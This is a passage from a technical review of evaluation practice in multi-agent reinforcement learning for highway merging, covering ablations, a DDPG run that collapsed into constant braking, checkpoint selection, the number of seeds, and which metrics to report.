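The paper's ablation, in which the researchers switched components on and off, doesn't remove these differences. Its cleanest comparison keeps the cooperative bonuses fixed and changes the algorithm, but that also replaces the table with a network. The ablation ran for 50 episodes on one seed. It does show that IQL was at a disadvantage in the main comparison, because sharing records between stations lowered its reward from 0.561 to 0.517. Plain IQL got 0.584, well below QMIX's 0.759, so this disadvantage explains only part of the gap.

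The scores also pool all 200 training episodes, and QMIX was close to its plateau after 25, so part of the 0.198 gap comes from faster learning rather than better final decisions. A stronger test would keep QMIX's station networks, remove the mixing network, train each station on its own Q-value, and test the finished policies separately from training.

The tabular result is weak evidence about deep independent learners that control vehicles, because their replay buffers and target networks each add drift. When *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated its experiments with DQN agents, the falling exploration rate accounted for less of the problem than it had with tables.

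### A calm curve over cars that only brake

*A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schester, 2024) shows the opposite danger, a curve that settles because the learners have stopped doing anything useful. Cars on a ramp and in the traffic lane learned to choose their acceleration, from −5 to 4 metres per second squared, using DDPG, the method TD3 builds on. The reward for a successful merge was 1,000, and the penalty for a collision was at least 100,000.

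Training ran for 10 million episodes. The average reward fluctuated, peaked at around 4.2 to 4.5 million episodes, then declined and levelled off after about 7 million. From then on, both kinds of car braked at the limit of −5 whatever the situation. Schester treats this as a local minimum that the networks couldn't leave. The output function may have contributed, since it flattens near its limits, leaving almost no gradient to move a network away from them.

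Schester found the problem by saving the networks every 25,000 episodes and testing each on a fixed grid of ramp lengths and starting positions. The test output included collisions and the balance between braking and accelerating. The best network came from episode 4,325,000. On ramps of 60 metres or more, it collided for only one combination of ramp length and starting position.

In a simpler version with three cars, the training curve alone was misleading. The cumulative average reward peaked at around a million episodes, but the network that performed best in testing came from episode 350,000. A cumulative average includes every earlier episode, so it keeps rising for some time after the driving starts to get worse. Two runs with identical settings also produced visibly different curves.

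The best of 400 saved networks did well on the grid of scenes used to select it partly by luck, so its collision rate isn't reliable until it is tested on new scenes.

### How many runs, and what to measure

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers on cooperative learning and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. It recommends ten training runs per method, 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps, 95% confidence intervals, and 320 further test episodes for the best policy from training. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey and found that many of the same omissions remained.

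The choice of tasks can change which algorithm looks best as easily as the number of seeds can. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft results for IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX. QMIX was the best over all 14 maps, but over a plausible selection of six, VDN performed equally well and learned faster. A road study that tests one merge at one traffic density uses a much narrower selection of tasks.

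The main lane-level studies used at most three seeds, which leaves wide uncertainty around the mean score. *CRAX* (2026) found that the 95% interval, averaged over its tasks, extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Even a narrow interval from three seeds can be misleading, because on two tasks three runs happened to agree closely but 17 further runs contradicted them.

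Opinions differ on how many runs are enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers five insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases, and warns that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking practice, recommends at least 100 before trusting confidence intervals calculated by resampling the runs. That many is impractical in most driving simulators, but ten is feasible in a light one such as highway-env. The extra runs matter most for detecting occasional collapses. If a method collapses in one run out of five, the chance of missing the problem is 51% with three seeds and 11% with ten.

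A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers have estimated the average run, while a tolerance interval gives the range that most individual runs fall into. A manufacturer would install one trained network, not the average of ten, so the tolerance interval is more useful to it. Plotting every run as a thin line behind the mean takes little effort and shows swings and collapses that averaging hides.

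Collisions, speed and completed manoeuvres should be reported together with the return, because any one of them can mislead on its own. Under the general reward, Han and colleagues' QMIX cars kept an average minimum gap of 21.9 metres at the 70% share, against 6.0 with the centred reward. But traffic under the general reward was moving at only 0.16 metres per second, so the larger gap is not evidence of safer driving. Cardei and colleagues found the same pattern among warehouse robots. In one layout, MAPPO's robots blocked one another far less often than IPPO's, but they made 0.12 deliveries per episode against 2.7.

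In Cardei and colleagues' task-sharing tests, there were 121 pairs of methods in which the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those pairs, one method's agents lost their turn to a conflict at least twice as often as the other's. For cars, the closest equivalent would be how often two of them choose the same gap, counted before any safety rule is applied.
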